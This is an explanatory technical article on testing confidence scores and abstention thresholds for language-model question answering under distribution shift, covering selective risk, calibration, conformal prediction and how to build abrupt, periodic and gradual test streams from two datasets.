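# Testing uncertainty and abstention in language models when the questions change

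## What is measured when a model may decline to answer?

In selective question answering, a system may withhold a language model's answer. The system scores each answer the model generates and replies "I don't know" when the score is too low. Researchers call this abstention. It is most useful where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as with a medical question. The idea is older than language models. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, cite a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition as early work. As far as they knew, they were the first in language processing to study abstention when the test questions differ from the training questions.

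It is hard to choose the confidence level below which a model should decline to answer, because the choice is usually based on questions already available, and users then ask different ones. A cut-off that kept errors rare on pub-quiz trivia may allow many more on search queries or medical questions. Some newer methods therefore keep adjusting the cut-off as questions arrive. Researchers test these methods on streams, which are long sequences of questions from two or more datasets in an order that the tester controls. A method can do well on a stream either because it finds a suitable cut-off for each dataset or because it settles on a single compromise whose errors are acceptable only on average. Researchers need to choose their measures carefully to distinguish the two.

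### From question to answer or abstention

When a question arrives, the language model writes an answer and a scoring function computes a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score reaches a threshold, the user sees the answer; otherwise the user sees "I don't know". Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, for example, allow 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds from 0 to 1. At 0 the system answers everything, and at 1 it answers nothing, because their scores are always below 1. The threshold determines which answers the user sees without retraining the language model.

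Abstention in this sense means declining to answer when the system is likely to be wrong, which is different from recognizing that a question has no answer. Kamath and colleagues tried using low confidence to flag questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. The better of their two methods scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that always makes the same choice.

### Two common confidence scores

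A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. But every further token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long answers score low merely for being long. The usual repair, which *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) credits to Malinin and Gales, is to take the geometric mean over the answer's n tokens:

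$$\text{token score} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

The length-normalised token probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their product is 0.432, and the cube root of that is about 0.76. Normalising can change how answers of different lengths rank. A six-token answer with probability 0.9 at every token has a product of 0.53, which is lower than the 0.6 of a one-token answer, but its geometric mean is 0.9, which is higher.

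Normalising for length has drawbacks. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) points out that one unusual word can pull the whole score down, even if it has no bearing on whether the answer is right. Three tokens at 0.9 and one at 0.1, for example, give a score of 0.52. Normalising can also remove useful information, because length sometimes helps to identify wrong answers. On three sets of mathematics problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that normalising made token-based scores worse at detecting wrong reasoning, and that length alone was a competitive signal.

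Agreement among sampled answers can be measured without access to the model's probabilities. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and counts how many of the sampled answers match the one it would give. If four out of five match, the score is 4/5 = 0.8. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) also counts the main answer as agreeing with itself, so the same five samples give a score of 5/6, or 0.83. Since "Curie" and "Marie Curie" may be the same answer, a second model often has to judge whether two wordings match in meaning. Lee and colleagues average such judgements over five samples.

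Agreement measures how reliably the model repeats an answer, and a model can reliably repeat a wrong one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level multiple-choice questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement scores are also coarse, so many answers can tie. When Lee and colleagues applied their agreement score to the newer GPT-5.4 on Natural Questions, a dataset of queries to Google's search engine, 44.5% of the answers tied at the maximum score, and 14.8% of the tied answers were wrong. Because no threshold can separate tied answers, the system can't reliably get its error rate on those questions below 14.8% except by abstaining on everything.

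### Selective risk, answer rate and target

Suppose a system meets N questions, answers C of them correctly and E of them wrongly, and abstains on the rest. Then, in the count form that *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses,

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}, \qquad \text{answer rate} = \frac{C+E}{N}$$

Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions the system chose to answer. The answer rate is the share of all questions that it answered. Many papers call this coverage, but that word can also mean how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one. The user sets a target, α, which is the highest selective risk they will accept. The aim is to keep selective risk at or below α while answering as many questions as possible.

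Both coverage and selective risk are necessary, since a system can make its selective risk small by answering almost nothing. If a system always abstains, its selective risk is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Lee and colleagues set the value to α by convention in that case, so a plot of their measure could show a system that never answers as exactly on target.

To illustrate the trade-off with an invented example, suppose the target is 10% and the score can only be high, medium or low. In an easy question set A, 70% of questions score high (2% of those answers are wrong), 20% score medium (15% wrong) and 10% score low (50% wrong). In a hard set B, 40% score high (8% wrong), 30% score medium (28% wrong) and 30% score low (60% wrong). There are three possible thresholds, excluding the one at which the model answers nothing.

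| The system answers when the score is | Selective risk on A | Answer rate on A | Selective risk on B | Answer rate on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.0% | 70% | 8.0% | 40% |
| High or medium | 4.9% | 90% | 16.6% | 70% |
| High, medium or low | 9.4% | 100% | 29.6% | 100% |

*Invented figures, for illustration.*

In the middle row for A, the system answers 90 of every 100 questions and gets 1.4 + 3.0 = 4.4 wrong on average, so its error rate on the questions it answers is 4.4/90, or 4.9%.

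The system can answer every question on A and still meet the target, but on B it meets the target only at the strictest threshold. Using A's best threshold on B produces nearly three times the permitted error rate. Using B's best threshold on A meets the target, but the system declines 30 of every 100 questions, including 22 it would have answered correctly.

### Ranking right above wrong, and meaning what the number says

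A confidence score can be good in two ways. It can rank answers well, so that right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It can also be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) describes as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester sorts answers into bins by score, compares each bin's average score with its share of right answers, and averages the gaps.

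A confidence score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. If a model is right 70% of the time and every answer scores 0.7, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to answer. If someone halves every value of a calibrated score that ranks answers well, the ranking stays the same, but the values no longer match how often the model is right.

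How well confidence scores rank a model's answers limits what any threshold can achieve on a given set of questions. Calibration, or at least a stable scale, matters when a tester reuses a threshold on a new set. A tester with labelled questions can find the threshold at which errors reach 10%, whatever scale the scores use. If the new questions have no labels, the tester has to assume that the same score still corresponds to the same error rate.

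A shift in the questions can make confidence scores poor estimates of accuracy while leaving their ranking mostly intact. *CorrectGuard* (2026) studies models that estimate whether a security filter has judged an input correctly. This task differs from question answering, but the measurement is the same. Across 13 held-out datasets, even the best-calibrated pairing had a calibration error of 0.206, meaning its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 points, while AUROC, which measures ranking, stayed high. Kamath and colleagues found a similar problem in a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Answers with a confidence score of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and about 45% of the time on questions from other datasets.

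They add that bad calibration on unfamiliar questions need not hurt selection among those questions, because the ranking within them may still be good. It does hurt selection in a stream that mixes unfamiliar questions with familiar ones. An unfamiliar answer scored slightly above 0.6 then outranks a familiar one scored slightly below, although the familiar one is far more likely to be right.

A change in the questions can also make confidence scores worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Del and colleagues scored confidence by agreement across eight samples for three open reasoning models and found an average AUROC of 0.835 on engineering questions and 0.668 on law. If the questions shifted from engineering to law, the selection of answers would be worse at every threshold, and recalibrating the scores would not help. Small changes in wording can also affect ranking. *Calibrated?*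 (2026) inserted clinically irrelevant mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion into medical questions. The AUROC of one medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, fell by up to 3.7 points, while that of GPT-5.1 rose.

In the invented example, both properties change. Counting ties as half, AUROC is 0.85 on A and 0.78 on B, so the score still ranks answers reasonably well on B, the hard set. The larger problem for a threshold is that answers scored "high" are wrong 2% of the time on A and 8% of the time on B.

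### Two forms of distribution shift

Distribution shift means the questions or scores a system encounters no longer follow the pattern of those it was tuned on. How well a threshold works depends only on how many questions fall at each score and how often the answers at each score are wrong. A shift can change either.

Suppose the mix of questions changes so that fewer are easy, but each score still carries the same chance of error. In the example, this would combine B's proportions (40, 30 and 30%) with A's error rates (2, 15 and 50%). Answering everything would then give 20.3% wrong, and answering only "high or medium" would give 7.6%. If instead the proportions stay at A's but the error rate at each score level changes to B's, answering "high or medium" gives 12.4% wrong, which is over the target. The change in mix would show up in the scores, but the change in error rates leaves the distribution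 of scores the same, so detecting it requires some information about which answers were right.

Lee and colleagues ran tests that come fairly close to each form. In one, they drew each question from Natural Questions with a fixed probability and otherwise from TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions, and compared streams with different proportions. As the share of Natural Questions went from 20% to 80%, GPT-5.4's selective risk over the stream rose from 7.0% to 13.8%, against a target of 10%. Risk within each dataset changed little across the proportions and the two models they tried, staying at about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA, so the overall risk followed the mix of questions. These results are for a method that adjusts its threshold as it goes.

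In another test, the questions, model and grading stayed the same, but the score switched halfway through from agreement to token probability, which changed how a given score related to correctness. Selective risk ended fairly close to the target after 30,000 questions, though not always below it, and was closer after 180,000.

The relation can also change by accident. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four datasets and varied only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as the scale. A threshold of 0.5 lies between the two averages, so whether an answer passed it could depend on the preceding text.

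Switching from one real dataset to another usually changes both the mix and the relation. In a stream made of A and B, the error rate for answers with a "high" score is between 2% and 8%, depending on the proportion of each set in the stream at that moment.

### Risk over a whole stream and over its latest stretch

On a stream, selective risk depends on where one starts counting. Cumulative risk counts from the beginning, and windowed risk counts only the most recent stretch, say the last w questions:

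$$\text{cumulative risk at } t = \frac{\text{wrong answers in questions } 1 \text{ to } t}{\text{all answers in questions } 1 \text{ to } t}$$

$$\text{windowed risk at } t = \frac{\text{wrong answers in questions } t-w+1 \text{ to } t}{\text{all answers in questions } t-w+1 \text{ to } t}$$

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. The questions then get harder, and 40 of its next 200 answers are wrong. Cumulative risk is 90/1,200, or 7.5%, which is under a 10% target, but risk over the last 200 answers is 20%. Cumulative risk also lags when a system improves. If 20% of the first 1,000 answers are wrong and the error rate then drops immediately to 5%, the system must give another 2,000 answers before its cumulative risk falls to 10%.

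Windowed risk reacts faster but is noisy. If the true error rate is 10%, the rate measured over a window of 50 answers is typically off by about 4 points, so a reading of 14% is weak evidence that the error rate has risen. With 1,000 answers the typical error is about 1 point, but questions from before a change stay in the window for a long time. Abstention makes this worse, since a window of 500 questions may hold only a few dozen answers.

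A tester who knows which dataset each question came from can also compute selective risk separately for each dataset. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set their target this way for models that choose among fixed options. They require risk below α in every regime, meaning every stretch of the stream with its own kind of data. This requirement is stricter than the guarantee in Lee and colleagues, which covers the stream as a whole. It is also hard to meet. With a 10% target and thresholds that had passed a statistical check on calibration data, risk still exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, even with the best score they tried. A cumulative figure can hide such failures, because on a stream that mixes A and B, a low risk on A can offset a high one on B.

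## What does a test on one unfamiliar dataset show, and what does it miss?

A simple way to test a confidence score or threshold under distribution shift is to set it on one dataset, then measure how it performs on another without updating it on the new questions. This design is older than tests on streams, and several studies from 2026 still use it.

The result's meaning depends on what the tester keeps fixed. If the tester keeps only the score fixed and picks the best threshold on the new questions, the result shows how well the score ranks answers there. If the tester keeps the threshold fixed too, the result shows whether users get the error rate they asked for. In the invented example above, the first test on B would report 8% errors, and the second, using A's threshold, would report 29.6%.

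### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT-base on SQuAD, where the model picks its answer out of a passage that comes with the question. They tested it on 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and between 18% and 48% on the other datasets, so a system that declined every unfamiliar question would have withheld many correct answers.

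The study compared two confidence scores: the probability the model gave its own answer, and the output of a separate model trained to predict whether that answer was right. This error predictor was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities among the candidate answers. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, which was always different from the unfamiliar dataset in the test. The five datasets besides SQuAD allow 20 pairings of a training dataset with a test dataset, and the results are averages over all 20.

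At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 48.2% of the questions using the model's own probability and 56.1% using the error predictor. An error predictor trained on the same number of questions from SQuAD alone reached 53.7%, so most of the gain came from having an error predictor, and the second dataset added the other 2.4 points. Using the second dataset to train the question-answering model instead gave 51.8%. A perfect ranking of the original model's answers would have allowed the system to answer 74.9%.

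The second dataset helped more when it resembled the one in the test. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets as passages, each helped with the other, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts. The error predictor may also have worked partly by recognizing which dataset a question came from. Passage length differs greatly between datasets, and without passage length as an input, the answer rate fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. When all the test questions were familiar, or all were unfamiliar, the predictor was barely better than the model's own probability.

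Kamath and colleagues used the test answers to find the threshold that gave 80% accuracy, so these answer rates measure how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. They don't show whether a threshold chosen beforehand would have kept errors to 20%. The automatic marking also rejected some acceptable answers. When the researchers inspected 100 confident answers marked wrong for one pair of datasets, they found that 62 were acceptable.

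### Calibration on a new dataset

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, recalibrate confidence scores without labelled answers. The model answers each calibration question twice, and they record whether the two answers agree and fit a rule that converts a score into the expected rate of agreement. In one version, the score is the length-normalised token probability, and in another, a small classifier learns it from the model's internal state at the end of its response. After fitting, the system needs only one response per question.

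The experiments used five Qwen3 models, one Nemotron model and three datasets. SciQ contains science questions, while TriviaQA and WebQuestions (WebQ) contain general-knowledge questions. Fitting on one dataset and testing on another gives six transfers. The table shows expected calibration error, averaged over models and datasets.

| Confidence score | Fitted and tested on the same dataset | Fitted on one dataset, tested on another |
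|---|---|---|
| Token probability, unadjusted | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled answers | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The unadjusted token probability and the 100-sample agreement score involve no fitting, so their errors barely change between columns. Recalibrated token probability has the lowest error on the same dataset, but its error nearly doubles on a new one, where the learned score does better. The reversal was stronger on mathematics, where recalibrated token probability had an error of 0.045 on the same dataset and 0.140 when Zollo and colleagues transferred it between two sets of problems. That was worse than the unadjusted token probability (0.101). They suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement changes from dataset to dataset.

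Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, froze an entire trained model. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward for the early estimate depended on how closely it matched the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the problem, and the reward for the later estimate on whether that particular answer was right. They chose the best version of each model on a separate set of mathematics problems, then tested it unchanged on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions). These are the results for the later estimate:

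| Test set | 7B accuracy | 7B calibration error | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B calibration error | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The mathematics row probably makes the models look a little better than they are, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to choose each version and to report its results. The other rows show that a tester who tried only one unfamiliar dataset could reach opposite conclusions depending on which one they chose. On GPQA, the larger model was almost as well calibrated as on mathematics but ranked its answers less well. On TriviaQA, its calibration error was five times as high as on mathematics, but it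 ranked its answers better.

Tests on new datasets can also reveal differences between methods that perform similarly on familiar questions. Finlay and colleagues trained another version with the rewards for the two estimates swapped. For the 7B model, the swapped version's calibration error was slightly lower than the original's on mathematics (0.024 versus 0.028), but much higher on TriviaQA (0.128 versus 0.082) and SimpleQA (0.529 versus 0.296).

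Neither study took a threshold set on one dataset and tested it on a new one. We can't predict the result from calibration error alone, because the error is the same whether scores are 10 points too high or 10 points too low. With a fixed threshold, scores that are too high let through too many wrong answers, while scores that are too low make the system decline questions it could have answered correctly.

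### Prediction sets with a cut-off from other questions

Two further studies do carry a cut-off over, but they use it to build prediction sets instead of to decide when to abstain. A prediction set contains every answer the system can't rule out, and coverage is the share of questions whose set contains the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions, the tester first takes calibration questions with known answers and scores each as one minus the probability the model gave the correct option. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is roughly the 90th percentile of these scores. The set for a new question then includes every option that, scored the same way, is at or below the cut-off. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the new questions are of the same kind as the calibration questions.

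Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, give more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. They convert each question into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell the n calibration questions from m new questions, for which they need no answers. If the classifier gives calibration question i a probability p of being one of the new questions, its weight is

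$$w_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \frac{n}{m}$$

With equal numbers of each, a question with p = 0.75 has a weight of 3, and one with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. The cut-off is the smallest score q for which

$$\frac{\text{total weight of calibration questions scoring } q \text{ or less}}{\text{total weight of all calibration questions} + \lambda} \geq 1-\alpha$$

Here 1 − α is the coverage the user wants, and λ is a safety margin, which Lin and colleagues set to the largest single weight. The margin makes the sets larger when few calibration questions are relevant. If 100 questions all have weight 1, the cut-off for 90% coverage is the 91st-lowest score. If instead one question has weight 10 and the other 99 have weight 0.2, the calibration weights total 29.8. Adding λ gives 39.8, and the condition requires 90% of that, or 35.8. No calibration score can satisfy it, so the set includes every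 option.

One study calibrated on one subject and tested on another for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions. It used 16 open models, including older ones such as Llama-2 and Falcon, and aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that the set of answers given for a question should include the correct one 90% of the time. With the ordinary cut-off, every model had some subject pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models the median pair also fell short. Reweighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the answer sets modestly larger. The improvement was greatest where coverage had been lowest.

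Reweighting mainly corrects for a change in the mix of questions. If questions that look alike produce different scores in the two subjects, coverage can still fall short. Lin and colleagues' bounds allow for this shortfall. The method also needs a batch of new questions before it can set the cut-off. Lin and colleagues leave a version for questions that arrive one at a time to future work.

### When the model changes too

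*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) studied models that developers keep training on new subject areas. Zhou and Cheng split TriviaQA into five areas by keyword, trained three open models on one area after another, and set aside 1,000 calibration questions from each area. They then built test sets with 3,000 questions from one area and 200 to 500 from each of the others, so the test sets no longer had the even mix of areas found in the calibration questions.

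Coverage was above the target when geography questions dominated the test, and below it when entertainment questions did, because the entertainment questions were harder for the models. Zhou and Cheng say geography was easier partly because it was the last area in training. A different training order might therefore have changed which test sets fell short of the target.

Their remedy is to estimate the mix of areas in the test and reweight or resample the calibration questions to match. They assign each test question to the area whose average embedding is closest to its own, then correct the counts using the error rates of this sorting on calibration questions. Suppose there are only two areas, and the sorting labels 90% of geography questions and 20% of entertainment questions as geography. If it labels 410 of 1,000 test questions as geography, the true number is about 300, since 90% of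 300 plus 20% of 700 is 410. On TriviaQA, the estimated number of questions in an area was off by 1% to 11% on average, and coverage after the correction was close to the target.

Zhou and Cheng also had to collect new answers to the calibration questions after every stage of training, because correcting the mix did not account for changes in the model. A frozen threshold therefore applies only to one version of a model and one kind of question, and a developer who updates the model needs to reset the threshold.

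### What a frozen test leaves out

With a frozen threshold, whether the system answers a question doesn't depend on where the question appears in the test. Suppose the system in the invented example gets 1,000 questions from A and 1,000 from B, and answers when the score is high or medium. On average it gives 1,600 answers, 160 of them wrong, so its selective risk over the whole test is 10% whatever the order of the questions. Order can matter for a method that changes its threshold during the test, so testers give such methods streams of questions in a controlled order.

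A frozen test also can't show how quickly a method recovers from a shift. Two methods might both start on B with A's threshold, which gives a 29.6% error rate, and eventually switch to the threshold that gives 8%. If one switches after 200 answers and the other after 5,000, they give about 59 and 1,480 wrong answers before switching. Testing their starting and final thresholds on B would give the same results for both. A frozen test can't show what happens if questions from A return, either. A method that no longer has the threshold for A would decline 30% of those questions until it found a better one.

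A frozen test also can't show how much feedback a method needs, because it doesn't let the method learn. One method might need to know after every question whether the model's answer was right, while another might need feedback only on the answers it showed.

A test should keep the threshold for answering fixed when the deployed system will get no feedback. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a mathematics tutor on a student's device, which must decide whether to answer a question or refer it to a teacher. If nobody tells the tutor which answers were right, it can't use its errors to correct the threshold, and a test that supplied this information would overstate how well the tutor would work in use. The tester should fix the threshold before seeing any answers from the new dataset, then report the answer rate and the selective risk, which is the error rate among answered questions.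 Calibrating on one dataset and testing on another, then swapping them, for several pairs would show whether the threshold fails by allowing too many errors or by declining too many questions. If the deployed system will be able to collect questions without answers, the test can also let it use such questions to reweight its calibration data before the threshold is fixed.

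## How is a shifting stream built from two question sets?

To see how a method moves its threshold, a tester has to decide which dataset supplies each question in the stream. The tester can write this decision as a schedule, q(t), the probability that question t comes from dataset B instead of dataset A.

### Three schedules and a procedure

In an abrupt shift, the stream changes once from A to B. If the stream has T questions and changes halfway, the schedule is a step:

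$$q(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \leq T/2 \\ 1 & \text{if } t > T/2 \end{cases}$$

In a periodic shift, the stream goes back and forth between A and B in blocks of L questions. The schedule is a square wave:

$$q(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lfloor (t-1)/L \rfloor \text{ is even} \\ 1 & \text{if } \lfloor (t-1)/L \rfloor \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, so the expression counts the complete blocks before question t. With blocks of 3,000, question 3,000 comes from A and question 3,001 from B.

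In a gradual shift, the chance of a question from B rises steadily through the stream. The schedule is a ramp:

$$q(t) = \frac{t}{T}$$

Each question still comes entirely from either A or B. A quarter of the way through the stream, each question has about a one in four chance of coming from B.

This procedure turns any schedule into a stream:

1. Have the language model answer every question in both datasets. Store each answer, its confidence score and whether it was right.
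2. Shuffle each dataset.
3. For each t from 1 to T, draw a random number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If it is below q(t), take the next question from B. Otherwise take the next question from A.
4. Record which dataset each question came from, but hide this from the methods under test.
5. Run every method on the same stream. Then go back to step 2 and repeat with new random numbers.

The first step takes the most work, but the tester needs to do it only once. If the model answers each question independently, its answers and scores don't depend on the order of the questions.

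### The streams of Lee, Jung and Park

Lee and colleagues built all three kinds of stream from Natural Questions, which supplied 79,000 questions, and TriviaQA, which supplied 93,000. Each stream had 30,000 questions. The abrupt stream took 15,000 from one dataset and then 15,000 from the other. The periodic stream alternated between the datasets in ten blocks of 3,000, and the gradual stream followed the ramp above from the first question to the last.

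Lee and colleagues ran every stream in both directions, so that each dataset came first in half of the tests. They used two models to answer the questions, GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller open model from Meta. Three shapes, two directions and two models make twelve tests. All had a target of 10%, and each was repeated 100 times with newly drawn questions. They graded the answers with another model, GPT-5.4-nano, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Its grades matched those of human graders on about 92% of a sample.

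All three streams contain the two datasets in equal parts. The abrupt and periodic streams have exactly 15,000 questions from each. In the gradual stream, the number varies by trial but averages 15,000 and is typically off by only about 70. A fixed threshold should therefore have nearly the same selective risk and answer rate on all three streams, and the best fixed threshold should be the same too. If a method that moves its threshold does clearly better on one stream than on another, the difference comes from the order of the questions. Lee and colleagues also ran streams with unequal parts, where the mix also affects the result.

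A tester can build a gradual stream with exactly equal numbers of questions from A and B by giving each question a random position. The tester draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each question, gives it the position 1 − √u if it comes from A or √u if it comes from B, and then sorts the questions by position. The share of questions from B still rises in a straight line. The tester can then use the same 30,000 questions in all three streams, so differences between the streams can't come from which questions were drawn.

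### How far the threshold has to move

Suppose a tester knows the best threshold for A and the best threshold for B, and calls the distance between them one gap. An ideal method would always use the best threshold for the current mix of questions. The three streams would require different movements from it:

| Stream | Points where the dataset changes | Distance an ideal threshold travels |
|---|---|---|
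| Abrupt | 1 | One gap, all at once |
| Periodic, ten blocks | 9 | Nine gaps, each all at once |
| Gradual | None that anyone can locate | One gap, spread over the stream |

The gradual stream switches between questions from A and B thousands of times, but no single switch marks the shift. In *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2017) make the same point about companies that slowly change how they handle cases such as insurance claims. The old behaviour fades out over an interval while the new one fades in, so there is no moment after which all cases differ from all earlier ones.

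In the invented example from the first section, the best threshold for the easy set A lets the system answer everything, while the best one for the hard set B lets it answer only when the score is high. When a stream of 30,000 questions switches abruptly from A to B, the best threshold switches with it at question 15,001. On a gradual stream, answering everything keeps errors within 10% until about question 890. From there to question 15,000, the best choice is to answer when the score is high or medium, and after that only when it is high. The middle threshold meets the target only for the mixture, because it allows too many errors on B alone.

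The gap between two datasets' best thresholds can be very wide. So many of GPT-5.4's answers to Natural Questions tie at the top agreement score that, with a target of 10%, the best threshold for that dataset alone is the one at which the system answers nothing. If two datasets had the same best threshold, the gap would be zero, and the threshold wouldn't need to move even in a periodic stream.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, measure the movement in the mix itself. They study classifiers for data in which the proportions of the classes change over time, and they add up the changes in those proportions from each round to the next. For two question sets, the corresponding sum is

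$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} |q(t) - q(t-1)|$$

V is 1 for the abrupt stream, 9 for the periodic one and just under 1 for the gradual one. Bai and colleagues' formula would give twice these values, because it counts both the rise in one share and the fall in the other. They prove a limit on how much more loss their method can have than one that uses the best model in every round. The limit grows with the cube root of V, so for streams of equal length it is about twice as high when V is 9 as when V is 1. It is nearly the same for the abrupt and gradual streams, although one changes in a single step and the other over 30,000 questions. A tester describing a stream therefore needs to report when the changes happen as well as their total size.

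### Where the designs come from

The three shapes come from research on data streams, where a change in the source of the data is called concept drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) credits the term to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger, and illustrates the main patterns with Kate, who reads the news. In sudden drift, Kate takes an interest in New Zealand meat prices when she has to write an article about them. In gradual drift, her interest in property news grows as she thinks about buying a flat. In a recurring context, she goes back to biographies of racing drivers from time to time.

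Žliobaitė distinguishes gradual drift, in which two sources are active and the chance of drawing from the new one rises, from incremental drift, in which the data pass through a series of slightly different sources. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) notes that researchers have debated whether these are really different. It also formally defines a kind of drift in which the chance that the new source is in force rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. Halfway through a shift between easy and hard questions, a gradual stream would contain half of each, while an incremental stream would contain only questions of medium difficulty.

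The formulas are also older than the tests on language models. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) uses a step function for abrupt drift. For gradual drift, it draws at random from two sources and changes the probability of choosing each one. Maaradji and colleagues used this kind of draw to simulate changes in a loan application process, crediting the technique to a 2010 paper by Minku, White and Yao. They started with records from the original process, then raised the chance of drawing from an altered version by 0.2 percentage points per record until it reached 100% after 500 records. They left 500 records without drift before changing back in the same way. Each simulated log had 10,000 records and nine gradual changes, so the drift was both gradual and periodic.

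Similar schedules are used in research on label shift, where the proportions of the classes change but the kind of examples within each class does not. A stream made from two question sets has the same structure if we treat the dataset as the class. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) describes tests on 100,000 rounds of small photographs, with class proportions that either stayed constant or alternated between two fixed mixes, at a period that was fixed in some streams and grew exponentially in others. Bai and colleagues used linear, square-wave and sinusoidal schedules, and one that switched the mix at random times. *Online Label Shift* (2023) also uses monotone and square-wave shifts, on six datasets of images, text and synthetic data.

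The names of the shapes vary between papers. In *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested prediction sets on photographs whose level of visual corruption changed every 500 images. Their "sudden" stream alternated between no corruption and the worst level, which is periodic in the sense used here. Their "gradual" stream moved up through levels 0 to 5, which is incremental in Žliobaitė's terms. *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) separates abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurrent drift. Comparing two studies requires their schedules, because the labels alone can mislead.

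### What a tester has to report

The three named shapes still leave many possible streams. As Žliobaitė points out, two sources can be arranged in 2ᵗ orders over t steps, and a test tries only a few of them.

Block length matters because methods need time to adjust. Suppose a method needs about 5,000 questions to settle after a change. In blocks of 15,000 it would have a suitable threshold for two-thirds of each block, and in blocks of 3,000 it would never settle. Block length also limits how the tester can measure risk. If blocks of 3,000 alternate between two datasets, any window of 6,000 questions contains exactly 3,000 from each, so the alternation would not show up in risk averaged over that window. Bhatnagar and colleagues used windows of 100 images in blocks of 500, which is short enough to show what happens within a block.

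Blocks of equal length also make the changes predictable. Žliobaitė doesn't count a seasonal pattern as concept drift if its timing is known with certainty, since the learner can prepare for it. A method that counted the questions could learn to switch thresholds every 3,000. Blocks of random length would prevent this.

A model gives too many wrong answers after the questions get harder and abstains needlessly after they get easier, so a test that runs in only one direction shows only one of these problems.

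For a gradual stream, the tester should say where the ramp begins and ends. Lee and colleagues' ramp fills the whole stream, so the mix is never constant. The incoming dataset supplies about 150 of the first 3,000 questions and about 2,850 of the last 3,000. Žliobaitė warns that the first few examples from a new source are easy to mistake for noise. A ramp with a steady stretch on either side, like the one Maaradji and colleagues used, would show whether a method can settle before the shift and again after it.

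The horizon, the total number of questions T, sets the speed of a gradual shift. Doubling T halves the slope of the ramp. The method under test may also depend on T. Lee and colleagues derive their method's learning rate from T, so the method makes smaller adjustments on longer streams. Increasing T from 30,000 to 180,000 would therefore change both the stream and the method, and the tester should say whether the method is given T in advance.

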